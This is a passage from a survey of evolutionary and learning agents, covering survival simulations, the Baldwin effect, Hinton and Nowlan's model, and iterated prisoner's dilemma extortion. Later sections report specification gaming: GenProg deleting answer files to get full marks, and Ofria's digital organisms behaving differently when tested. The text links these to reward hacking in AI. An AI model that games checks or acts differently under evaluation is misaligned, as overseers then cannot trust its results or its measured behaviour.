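The original study included few of its settings, no code and no measures of uncertainty. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rebuilt its simulated world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times from matching starting conditions. A run ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

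In some populations, lists of two rules replaced the neural networks. How strongly each rule applies depends on what the agent senses, and the second rule has influence only to the extent that the first does not apply. Learning and mutation adjust the rules, so these agents are not scripted, although their controllers look more like scripts than neural networks do. The table gives the average number of steps a population lasted.

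| Controller | Learning and evolution | Learning only | Evolution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1,075 | 1,015 | 837 | 905 |
| Rule lists | 1,277 | 1,149 | 1,013 | not run |

The three main conditions keep their original ranking. Adding learning to an evolving population gained about 240 steps with neural networks and 264 with rule lists, while adding evolution to a learning population gained only 61 and 128, respectively. The cut-off at step 2,000 probably understates the learners' advantage, because 12 per cent of the neural populations with both learning and evolution were still alive at that point, against 2 per cent of those with evolution alone.

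Evolution alone did worse than leaving the random weights unchanged, and slightly worse than moving at random, which kept a population going for 864 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not explain this. Few generations fit into two thousand steps, which would explain why evolution didn't improve survival but not why it reduced it.

The type of controller mattered about as much as learning did. Rule lists that evolved without learning lasted as long as neural networks that learned without evolving. An agent that does not learn can therefore match a learner with a worse design, even where learning helps both designs.

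In all these comparisons, each population lived alone in its world. Time to extinction therefore measures how well a kind of agent sustains itself, which may differ from how well it competes with other kinds. For example, agents that breed fast and eat all the plants could displace slower breeders and then starve.

### How a successful population died out

Ackley and Littman let one well-adapted population run far beyond the original time limit. It did well for a very long time and then went extinct. They connect its long success with the Baldwin effect and its extinction with what they call shielding.

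Evidence for the Baldwin effect comes from how much genes varied between agents. Agents with a damaged copy of a gene that matters leave fewer descendants, so the population stays nearly uniform at that gene, while mutations build up in genes that don't matter. Early in the runs, the genes for rating food as good were fairly uniform, while those for the starting tendency to approach food varied. Agents were learning to approach food, and they needed to rate it as good to do so. Later the pattern reversed. Agents approached food from birth, and the genes for rating it as good began to vary. Mitchell and Forrest add that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength.

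Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo use "shielding" to mean that a good inherited action network protects a bad learning network from selection. Suppose a mutant's evaluation network rates food as bad. In the early population, this mutant would learn to avoid food and die. In the later population, it would approach food from birth and may well eat and reproduce before learning changes its behaviour much, so the fault would hardly reduce its number of offspring.

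Faults like that can spread by luck. A rule of thumb in population genetics is that chance outweighs selection when a fault reduces offspring by a fraction smaller than about 1/N, where N is the population size. In a population of 100, that means any fault that reduces offspring by less than about 1 per cent. The whole population could end up with bad goals while its behaviour still looked healthy.

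The wrong learning goal becomes harmful when agents have to rely on learning again. For example, a mutation might weaken their inborn tendency to approach food. Learning would once have repaired the damage, but with the wrong goal it makes the damage worse. Longer lives could also be harmful because they give misdirected learning more time to undo good instincts.

Learning can also shield bad instincts from selection. If an agent is born tending to walk away from food but soon learns better, it will leave nearly as many offspring as one born with the right tendency. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that individual learning kept poorly adapted agents alive where evolution alone led to extinction, but that it also hid their faults. Marriott and Chebib (2014) studied an evolving colony whose agents could learn individually and from each other. Selection strongly favoured learning when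 it was useful, and this could suppress selection for reproduction or greater fitness.

Selection acts on an agent's behaviour, whichever network produces it. If either network is enough to make the agent approach food, selection does little to preserve the other. Learning therefore partly protects a population while its instincts are poor, but this protection can disappear unnoticed once the instincts are good.

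### Where the goals come from

Evolved goals matter this much because a learner needs them. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning must follow some evaluation of what is good. If an agent learned that evaluation too, it would need another to guide that learning, and so on, so at least one must be inborn. In animals, pleasure and pain provide this evaluation. Because pain is distinct from injury, animals had to evolve a tendency to feel pain in circumstances that harm them.

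Batali and Grundy thought that Ackley and Littman had made this step fairly easy, because their evaluation network received the agent's own health and energy as inputs. These two quantities determined which agents died and which reproduced, so positive weights on them were nearly enough to give an agent reasonable goals.

In Batali and Grundy's own worlds, the agent sees only a four-digit binary number that identifies the state of the world. In one of these worlds, each of the four possible actions flips one digit. A state with two ones is worth +1, a state with three or four ones is worth −1, and the rest are worth nothing. Because the agent must flip a digit at every step, it cannot stay in a good state. The best it can do is alternate between one and two ones, for an average of half a point per step. Nothing in its input says which states are good, so evolution has to build that in. (Batali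 and Grundy wrote the values of the states, so fitness here is designer-set, but they did not give the values to the learners.)

In some of the simulated worlds, populations evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve behaviour. Learners in these worlds did better than agents whose behaviour was entirely inborn, and behaviour that early generations had to learn became increasingly inborn in later ones. This did not happen in other worlds or with other agent designs.

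The evolved evaluations also had systematic distortions, many of which helped. For example, a hypothetical agent that treated a hazard as far worse than it is would be wrong about its world, but it might learn to avoid the hazard sooner. Selection favours evaluations that lead to good behaviour, whether or not they are accurate.

Even a helpful evaluation can stop being helpful when conditions change. Abrantes and colleagues point out that evolution slowly brings an agent's rewards into line with its fitness, but when many agents evolve together, each changes the conditions for the others. Evolution then has no fixed set of rewards to settle on. The predators in Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's version of the Ackley–Littman world follow a fixed script, chasing agents they can see and otherwise wandering. If they could instead evolve to wait beside plants, an inherited attraction to plants could become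 harmful, and agents that learned efficiently from it would walk into danger sooner.

Bailey's Ents partly avoid the delay. Mothers pass on the rewards they have revised, so a useful correction does not have to wait for a mutation. Offspring presumably inherit their mothers' mistakes too.

Rewards can also leave out something that fitness depends on. In Griffioen and colleagues' simulation, learning worked against evolution until they added a reward for mating, probably because mating did nothing for an agent's own survival and agents learned to avoid it. Ackley and Littman's agents had no separate action for reproduction, so they could not learn to refuse it.

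Abrantes and colleagues use a gene-tracking reward that avoids this gap by crediting an agent for the survival of its relatives, including its offspring. They report that agents trained with this reward survived and reproduced better in two simple environments than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm.

### When learning uses up resources

Thomsen and Rasmussen's ten-bit agents do not have to evolve a sense of what is good, because they can read their income directly. Every correct bit adds the same amount to that income, so a single trial shows whether a change helped. This design makes learning about as easy as it can be. The results are most useful for showing what happens when the main drawback of learning is the resources it uses.

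Thomsen and Rasmussen began with populations of a single type, in which only about one agent in ten had any correct bits. The Lamarckian population improved fastest. Selection at first favoured high curiosity, but by about step 100 trials were doing more harm than good, and by step 500 no curiosity was left. But when they capped curiosity at 1 per cent, the Lamarckian population improved more slowly than the other two because it had no copying errors to supply new behaviour.

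In the Baldwinian population, trials became harmful only around step 425, and curiosity never disappeared. Thomsen and Rasmussen attribute this to copying errors in the string that sets curiosity. But they also describe Baldwinian copying as leaving this string unchanged. If so, the only levels of curiosity available to selection were those present at the start.

The types then competed in mixed populations, and the experimenters varied how many resources each type needed to learn and to copy itself. The Lamarckian and Baldwinian types did worse as either requirement rose, and in most settings the Baldwinian type ranked between the other two.

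Under these rules, learners need more income both to reach a higher reproduction threshold and to cover the resources used in trials. Suppose learners must hold 12 units before they copy themselves, while Darwinian agents still need 10. Parents split their resources equally with their offspring, so a new learner has to gather 6 more units and a new Darwinian agent 5. To reproduce at the same rate, the learner needs 20 per cent more income after subtracting what its trials use. With curiosity at one half, trials use 0.05 units per step.

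Against a Darwinian agent with six correct bits, this learner needs eight correct bits to stay ahead. Against one with eight, it would need more than ten, but there are only ten bits. Even a learner that had found all ten and stopped experimenting would copy itself every 6 steps, while a Darwinian agent with nine correct bits would do so about every 5.6 steps. Learners can therefore win early, while their rivals are badly adapted, and still lose before those rivals become perfect.

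Changing the target restores the learners' early advantage. The Lamarckian type did best and the Darwinian type worst when the environment changed quickly. The order reversed under slow change because learners were still held back by trials they seldom needed.

This result is compatible with the failure of learning under rapid change in the previous section's alternating world, because whether change is rapid depends on how fast agents learn. With Thomsen and Rasmussen's default settings, half of the target's bits flip on average every 100 steps. In that time, a fully curious Lamarckian lineage can run 100 trials. A Darwinian agent with five correct bits copies itself about every ten steps, with one copying error per ten copies, so a single line of descent would try roughly one new variation before the target changed again. Darwinian populations partly make up for this by having many agents,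 each with different errors.

### Complex behaviour without learning

The advantage of numbers is much greater in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), whose simulated worlds can hold 60,000 agents or more. Each agent has its own neural network of 10,000 to 25,000 weights. Agents receive no rewards or scores and do not learn during their lives. An agent that has gathered enough resources can produce an offspring, which inherits its parent's weights with small random changes.

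Agents need water, energy and biomass, a material they use to build offspring and leave behind when they die. The total amount of biomass never changes. In a world with the sea on one side and a beach on the other, the agents first multiplied in the water. Some wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died, which gradually moved biomass from the sea to the land. In one typical run, the population in the water shrank as the biomass there ran out, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

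Agents with a compass did better. In a comparable run, at about step 150,000, some of them began to walk inland, eat the biomass of the dead and return to the sea. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run at two million steps. In worlds of this size (256 by 256 squares), all four runs without a compass ended in extinction, and none of the four with a compass did.

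These networks have no memory, so an agent on land cannot recall which way it came. It can sense its direction and how much water it is carrying, and might need only a fixed rule linking the two, such as going inland when full and turning back towards the sea when water runs low. Survival depended on the shape of the land, which fits this explanation. Agents with a compass survived in every run on an island or an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water. They sometimes died out around a lake and along a channel, where no such simple rule works.

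In other experiments, Bejjani and colleagues gave agents a view of the surrounding squares. These agents spent less time moving and more time eating, and their populations were larger and steadier. They attacked fairly rarely, but made about 75 kills per 100 attacks. Blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently because they crowded together, so a high kill rate alone is not proof of skilled hunting.

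Elaborate behaviour can therefore evolve without learning, but these worlds suit inherited rules. The sea stays in the same place for two million steps, so a rule that worked for the parent will usually work for the offspring. Under Stephens's predictability condition, learning then adds little. The food did move as biomass built up inland, but this took tens of thousands of steps.

Populations in small worlds were also more likely to die out before any agent found a way to use the biomass on land. With 30,000 agents, some mutant is much more likely to find its way back to the sea before the rest die. Large numbers may therefore help keep a population alive until better instincts evolve, as learning did in Griffioen and colleagues' simulation. Bejjani and colleagues had no learning agents for comparison, so it is unknown whether learners would have reached the biomass sooner or survived in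 small populations.

*Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) compared agents with and without learning in one ecology. Up to 10,000 cells, each with its own neural network, gathered energy, fought and reproduced on a grid. In one type of population, cells changed only through evolution. In two others, they also learned during life from rewards, such as 1.5 points for reproducing and 1 for winning a fight. Ge and Cheng wrote these rewards, so they set the learners' goals, even though survival decided which cells left copies.

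Each type trained for 50,000 generations, in three runs with a small network and three with a large one. With the small network, learning cells scored about twice as high on a measure combining age, offspring and energy, and lived more than twice as long on average (over 60 steps, against 29), but their populations were about a sixth smaller.

Ge and Cheng then took the network of one top-scoring cell from each run and tested these networks in pairs. They filled half of a new population with copies of one network and half with copies of the other, then compared their numbers over 5,000 steps. Small networks that had only evolved beat each of the five other kinds in at least two of three matched runs. Large networks that had only evolved lost to each of the other kinds in at least two of three. Neither result is secure, because there were only three runs of each kind and the training code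 had known faults.

Learning was also switched off during these contests. In training, every newborn in the learning populations had started with a random output layer, the part of the network that chooses the final action, and had to learn it from scratch. The copies used in the contests kept their trained output layer. The small networks that had only evolved therefore beat rivals that no longer had to relearn anything at birth but also could not adapt to their opponent.

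## Experiments where the designer's score decides

Ge and Cheng's learners followed rewards that the designers wrote, but which cells left copies still depended on survival. In many other experiments, the designer also defines fitness. Scoring every agent on the same task makes agents easier to compare, but the outcome then depends on the scoring formula as well as on the agents.

### One good combination in a million

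*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes an imaginary organism whose neural network has 20 possible connections. The network helps the organism only if all 20 are right, so 19 correct connections are worth no more than none. If each gene switches its connection on or off, there are 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, about a million. Selection cannot favour any of them until some organism happens to have the right one.

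Hinton and Nowlan therefore added a third form of each gene, which lets the organism set the connection during its life. The organism learns by setting all its undecided connections at random on each trial, and it stops if the whole network is right. If even one gene fixes its connection wrongly, the organism can never succeed. Offspring inherit undecided genes as undecided, whatever the parent discovered, so inheritance is Baldwinian.

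Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the score as a formula. An organism that succeeds on guess $g$, out of a maximum of 1,000, receives

$$w=1+19\left(1-\frac{g}{1000}\right).$$

An organism born with the right network scores 20, and one that never finds it scores 1. The population has 1,000 members, and an organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its score. Each offspring inherits a stretch of genes from one parent and the rest from another, without mutation. At the start, about a quarter of all genes are right, a quarter are wrong and half are undecided.

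With these settings, about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes. Each typically has about 13 undecided genes, and the chance that at least one of these organisms finds the right network is a little over 40 per cent. If one succeeds on guess 400 and all the others score 1, it scores 12.4 and becomes a parent about 25 times on average, compared with about twice for each of the others. Its genes spread, wrong genes become rarer, and more of the next generation can learn.

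Without learning, Hinton and Nowlan's populations never solved the problem. Even an organism that happened to have the right combination of genes would usually have failed to pass it on, because most of its offspring would have inherited some wrong genes from the other parent. Hinton and Nowlan estimated that a good parent would have fewer than one good offspring on average without learning, and more than one with it. Houghton's explanation, in *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), is that learning gives value to part of a gene set that would otherwise be useless until complete.

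In the earlier sections' models, learning helped because the world changed or because agents started out badly adapted. Here the right answer never changes, but learning still helps by making it easier for evolution to find. This benefit depends on the problem. Thomsen and Rasmussen's ten-bit agents earned more for every correct bit, so selection could improve them one bit at a time without learning. Hinton and Nowlan accept that their effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have little to guide it, and Fontanari and Santos doubt that nature contains structures that are useless until complete.

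The organisms also start with the ability to recognise the right network as soon as they find it, whereas Batali and Grundy's agents had to evolve this kind of ability. Hinton and Nowlan point out that it has to exist before learning can guide evolution.

### What the penalty for slow learning does

The formula gives higher scores to organisms that need fewer guesses. Hinton and Nowlan could instead have given 20 points for any success within 1,000 guesses. The table compares the average scores of organisms with no wrong genes under the two rules.

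| Undecided genes | Score with the penalty for guesses | Score if any success earned 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 19.96 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| 13 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Both rules lead a population from 15 undecided genes down to about eight. Below that, the rule without a penalty gives almost no advantage to having fewer, so each generation would still have to learn the last few connections. The rule with a penalty continues to favor agents born with them.

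Even with the penalty, replacing the last undecided gene with a correct one raises the score by only 0.2 per cent. In a population of 1,000, chance outweighs selection for advantages below about 0.1 per cent. Hinton and Nowlan noticed that many undecided genes remained at the end of their runs.

Fontanari and Santos conclude that the original simulation showed only that selection favours learners. Showing the Baldwin effect also required the learned network to become inborn, so they ran the simulation until all organisms were genetically identical. The right network became fully inborn in 16.7 per cent of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that without learning this would happen in about one run in 10 million. In the other runs with learning, a wrong or undecided gene took over at one or more positions, and without mutation the population could not get the correct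 gene back.

The limit of 1,000 guesses also affects the result. Hardly any organism succeeds if the limit is very low, and if it is very high, each guess subtracts so few points that nearly perfect organisms score about as well as perfect ones. Fontanari and Santos estimate that the learned network is most likely to become inborn with a limit of about 256. They also made the limit heritable and found that selection does not settle on the best value for the population. This may be because, under the formula, an organism with a higher limit loses fewer points for the same number of guesses, so it benefits even when the higher limit makes the inborn solution less likely to spread.

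If nearly half the genes in the starting population are right, nearly half are wrong and very few are undecided, the result reverses, and learning makes the inborn solution less likely.

### Which winners were still learning

Guessing until something works is a very crude kind of learning. Le (2019), in *Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks*, tested a more realistic kind in a simulated world called MiniWorld, where 20 agents compete for 50 pieces of food. An agent's sensors detect only whether food is close by on its left, in front or on its right. At each step, the agent turns slightly left or right, or goes straight ahead. Its score is the amount of food it eats in 5,000 steps.

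Le's learners have two neural networks, somewhat like Ackley and Littman's agents. The first network chooses the action. The second produces a target output, and learning moves the first network's output towards that target. The second network's weights stay fixed for life. Inheritance is again Baldwinian. Le compared these agents with agents that evolved but could not learn, and with learners whose weights were random in every generation. Le ran each kind of population 30 independent times, for 100 generations each time.

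On an easy map, where the food lay straight ahead of the agents' starting positions, agents that both evolved and learned got about 40 more pieces of food per agent than those that only evolved. Agents that learned from random weights did no better than those that only evolved. On a harder map, where the food lay off to one side, agents that only evolved ate nothing. Agents that learned from random weights did slightly better, and agents that both evolved and learned did much better.

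The result on the harder map is weaker evidence for learning than it looks. When no food is nearby, all three sensors read zero, so a fixed network without memory chooses the same action at every step. Whatever its weights, the agent either goes straight, which misses the food on this map, or turns in a small circle. Learning changes the network over time, so an agent can turn for a while and then go straight. But a very short script could do the same. Five turns of 9 degrees in the right direction, followed by a straight run, would take an agent from the starting area to the middle of the food.

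The easy map gives a fairer comparison because agents without learning could reach the food there. The learners still had a second network that evolution could change, and Le did not test the evolved learners with learning switched off. The winners did learn during scoring, so they were learning agents.

In *Evolution of Human-Competitive Agents in Modern Computer Games* (2006), Priesterjahn, Kramer and colleagues bred players for the shooting game Quake3 and tested them against the game's scripted opponent. Each evolved player has a list of rules, usually 100. Each rule pairs a map of the nearby area with an action, and ten times a second the player carries out the rule whose map best matches its surroundings. Evolution changes the rules between generations, but they stay fixed during a fight, so even the winning players did not learn while fighting.

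Each player fought the scripted opponent for one minute. Its score was the weighted damage it did minus the weighted damage it took. The best players were ahead after five to seven generations, and by the end of the 72 generations they did up to 3,400 points more damage than they took. Most of their behaviour came from very few rules. In the best player, three of the 100 rules accounted for about 80 per cent of the switches between rules and repeats of the same rule. But when Priesterjahn and colleagues removed the other 97, the player had trouble in corners and when it lost sight of its opponent.

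In this experiment, after three days of automated search, a frozen trained agent beat a scripted agent that always played the same way in a one-room arena. Priesterjahn and colleagues left the study of agents that learn during a fight to future work.

Other players evolved without the scripted opponent, in two populations that fought each other for 200 generations. These players fought the script about evenly, and some beat it by up to 1,000 points. Their advantage was smaller than that of players trained against the script, but such training cannot explain their success because they had never met the script before.

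Search before use and learning during use can also work together. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a six-legged robot built by Antoine Cully and colleagues in 2015. Evolution in a simulator produced a large collection of ways to walk. When the real robot was damaged, it tried some of them and took less than two minutes to find one that still worked. The designers' score selected the ways of walking in the collection, and learning let the robot adapt to damage that nobody could have specified in advance.

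### Opponents that keep changing

When two populations evolve against each other, a good score may only mean that the current opponents are easy to beat. Simione and Nolfi studied this problem with simulated predator and prey robots in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019). Predators scored higher the sooner they touched the prey, and prey scored higher the longer they escaped.

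Populations of predator and prey robots that evolve against each other can cycle through the same behaviours. Suppose that predators become good at catching prey that flee in straight lines. Prey that swerve then take over, followed by predators that catch swerving prey. If these new predators are bad at catching prey that flee straight, fleeing straight returns, and then so does the old predator behaviour. Each change improves the robots' scores against their current opponents, but the robots may never get better overall.

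Simione and Nolfi's remedy was to select robots partly on their results against opponents they had not trained against. They trained ten robots at a time against ten of the 80 opponents, chosen to differ in which robots could beat them. After 100 generations, they tested the trained robots against all 80 opponents and kept the best performers. This eliminated robots that had improved against their ten training opponents but become worse against the rest.

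They ran this method and ordinary coevolution five times each, for 150,000 generations per run. In ordinary coevolution, every robot met every current opponent, and this produced no lasting improvement against either earlier or later opponents. With the filter, predators from the last generation scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000 and about 0.25 against prey from their own generation. Predators improved against the final generation of prey until around generation 80,000, and prey improved against the final predators until around generation 120,000.

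Simione and Nolfi also observed that the robots adjusted to their current opponent during a chase. A robot scored against many opponents would benefit from this, because a fixed way of chasing is unlikely to work on all of them. Whether the robots were learning is less clear. Their genes set the strengths of all the connections in their neural networks, and these strengths did not change during life. However, each network had ten internal neurons with connections back to one another, so its state could carry information from one moment to the next.

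A robot that turns left whenever its opponent does is only reacting, while one that predicts the next turn from several earlier ones has learned something about its opponent. Both could look adaptive on video. Resetting the internal neurons halfway through a chase would help tell them apart, since a robot that had only been reacting should do about as well afterwards. Simione and Nolfi based their conclusions on watching the robots and reported no such test. The safest description is that the winners were frozen trained agents with short-term memory, which may have let them learn within a single chase of up to 100 seconds.

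### When a high score means something else

When Priesterjahn and colleagues gave damage done and damage taken equal weight in the score, some players evolved to run away. When they gave damage done double weight, players tended to become suicidal. They solved this by starting with the double weight and gradually reducing it to equal weight over about 30 generations, so that players learned to attack before they could gain much by fleeing.

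In 1994, Karl Sims evolved both the bodies of virtual creatures made of connected blocks and the neural networks that moved them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that he scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some adding a somersault to get further. Falling from a height gives a body speed without coordinating its limbs, so evolution found it sooner than walking. Sims then let each body settle before scoring began.

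Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. The simulator calculated movement in small time steps, and its errors added up when a body part moved very fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. Sims had to fix the simulator rather than change the score, which already rewarded the swimming speed and jumping he wanted.

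A corrected score can have a new loophole. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better, and it was only possible to tell that they were not jumping by watching them.

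GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, scores candidate repairs by how many tests they pass. Given a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether its output was in order, it produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another case, one candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave full marks to that candidate and all the others. A human programmer would know that neither change was a repair, but the score counted only passed tests.

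One failure in evolving learning agents shows that a high score on a learning task does not prove learning. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune gave simulated agents objects to eat or avoid, and changed at random which ones were poisonous in each generation. This made inherited knowledge of the objects useless, so a good score should have required learning. But food and poison always alternated. High-scoring networks evolved that ignored the objects almost completely and used the opposite of their last reward to decide whether to eat the next one. This fixed rule, with one piece of memory, worked until the experimenters randomised the order.

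Selection on a score can also eliminate mutation, the source of new behaviour. In one digital-evolution experiment, the mutation rate could itself evolve, and it fell to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so lineages that mutated less did better in the short run, but once the rate reached zero they could no longer improve.

These stories show what can happen but not how often, because the collection's organisers chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising, and only failures that somebody noticed could be included. Still, the organisers are experienced in the field, and they call a mismatch between the intended and actual target probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises its practitioners. They connect this mismatch with reward hacking in AI, where a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Language-model agents have since exploited written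 scores too.

### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

To study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, Charles Ofria needed to stop them from copying themselves faster. The organisms were small programs that received numbers as input. A program that performed certain tasks could run faster and so copy itself sooner. Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

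The organisms' copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying themselves, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in their normal environment.

Ordinary selection on fixed programs is enough to explain this apparent deception. For example, two mutants might both perform a new task that would let them copy themselves 10 per cent faster. The first performs the task whatever its input, so it is fast in the test and the system removes it. The second has a further accidental change that stops it from copying when it receives certain numbers, which happen to include the test inputs, so it looks slow in the test and stays in the population.

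Those numbers are rare in the normal environment, so the second mutant keeps nearly all of its advantage. If its descendants multiply 10 per cent faster per generation than the other organisms, they can go from one organism in 10,000 to half the population in about 97 generations. They don't need to know that a test exists, want to pass it or learn anything during their lives. Their program only responds to certain numbers, and the test removed the relatives that lacked that response.

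The test may also have preserved this response. If the system compared each mutant's test result with its parent's, a parent that stopped copying in the test would have scored zero. The system would then have removed any descendant that lost the response, because that descendant would have scored higher than its parent. A descendant that kept the response could have become much faster in the normal environment and still passed the test.

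Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment, so that organisms could no longer identify the test by its inputs. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in its test and therefore passing. If it passed, its exact copies were not tested, because only a new mutation triggered a test.

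Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Because he now checked organisms during their normal lives, behaving differently in a separate test no longer helped them.

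## Tournaments between learning and scripted players

When Simione and Nolfi's robots evolved against each other, it was hard to say why one beat another, because each robot's behaviour depended on the connections in its neural network. Game tournaments are easier to analyse because a player's whole strategy may consist of a few numbers, and we can sometimes calculate exactly what it will score against another strategy.

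### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets more points by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each get fewer points than two cooperators. In the iterated version, the same players meet for many rounds and can respond to earlier moves.

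Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It reacts to its opponent but is still a scripted agent. Against a player that always defects, it loses the first round 5–0 and ties the rest 1–1, so over ten rounds it averages 0.9 points per round while the defector averages 1.4.

A tournament becomes an evolutionary contest when scores determine how common each strategy is in the next generation. One simple rule multiplies each strategy's share by its average score and divides by the population's average score. If half the players use tit-for-tat and half always defect, in ten-round matches, tit-for-tat averages 1.95 per round across all opponents and defectors average 1.2. Tit-for-tat does better because it earns 3 per round against its own kind, while defectors earn only 1 against each other. In the next generation, about 62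 per cent of players use tit-for-tat. Although tit-for-tat loses every match against a defector, its share grows from any starting level above about 6 per cent.

### A script that profits from a learner

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, describe scripts that force a fixed relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the opponent does. Some of these are extortion strategies. An extortion strategy with factor 3 makes its own surplus three times the opponent's, where a player's surplus is the amount by which its average score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

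The script responds only to the last round. The table shows the probability that it cooperates next, and how far that probability differs from its last move (counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0).

| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change | Script's surplus minus three times the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the script cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
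| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Over a long match, the changes must average zero, because the script's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall for ever. In every row, the last column is 26 times the change, so it must average zero too. The script's average surplus is therefore three times the opponent's. The opponent can affect how often each row occurs, but this does not alter the ratio. (Press and Dyson prove the result with determinants, which is why the literature calls these "zero-determinant" strategies.)

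Now suppose the opponent is a learner that adjusts its strategy in small steps to raise its own score. Every gain it makes gives the script three times as much, and it does best by always cooperating. Let $c$ be the fraction of rounds in which the script then cooperates. In the long run, it must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back:

$$\tfrac{2}{13}\,c=\tfrac{7}{26}\,(1-c),\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\tfrac{7}{11}.$$

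The two scores follow from the payoffs:

$$s_{\text{script}}=3\cdot\tfrac{7}{11}+5\cdot\tfrac{4}{11}=\tfrac{41}{11}\approx3.73,\qquad s_{\text{learner}}=3\cdot\tfrac{7}{11}+0\cdot\tfrac{4}{11}=\tfrac{21}{11}\approx1.91.$$

In all of Press and Dyson's numerical experiments, the learner reached full cooperation, but they did not prove that it always does. A longer memory would not help the learner, because they proved that, against an opponent that remembers one round, any strategy with a longer memory has the same results as some strategy that also remembers one round.

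The learner succeeds by its own standard, since it scores 1.91 instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting. A player who believed that the extortioner might relent could refuse to cooperate, lowering both scores, in the hope of a fairer split later. But refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has set its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, so the script's inability to learn gives it the advantage.

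The same logic can work against an extortioner. Tit-for-tat forces the two scores to be equal in the long run, so when an extortioner plays against it, both end up with a surplus of zero. If the extortioner could learn, it would do better by becoming fair. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation in this way.

People can also give in to extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human volunteers played against fixed computer programs. When the games were long and the volunteers knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have under mutual cooperation.

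### Extortioners meeting their own copies

Extortion works only against an opponent that gives in. When two extortioners with factor 3 meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's, so both must be zero. They earn 1 point per round, the same as two players who always defect.

This limits how far extortion can spread. Among players who always cooperate, a rare extortioner earns 3.73 while the others earn about 3, so extortioners multiply. As they become common, they meet each other more often, and their advantage disappears when they make up four ninths of the population. By then the average score has fallen from 3 to about 2.5. Among tit-for-tat players, extortioners cannot spread, because they earn 1 from everyone while tit-for-tat players earn 3 from each other.

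Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, matched a related script that holds every opponent to 2 points per round against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1. The script earns about 2.45 against Pavlov's 2, so it wins every match. But two Pavlov players earn 3 each, while two copies of the script earn only 2 each. Pavlov therefore does as well as the script against the script and better against Pavlov, so it earns more on average in any mixture of the two. In Adami and Hintze's calculations, Pavlov drove the script to extinction even when the script began with 90 per cent of the population.

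A script could avoid this problem by recognising its own kind. Adami and Hintze calculate that a version that cooperates with its copies would displace players who always defect, if it started as more than a fifth of the population. They expect any such advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve ways to defeat the recognition. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017) reports that self-recognition emerged in an evolutionary study of the game.

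Extortioners also don't play against their own copies when the two sides come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion has much better prospects with two separate populations than within one. Within a single population, extortion cannot be the outcome of evolution, but it can help cooperation get started.

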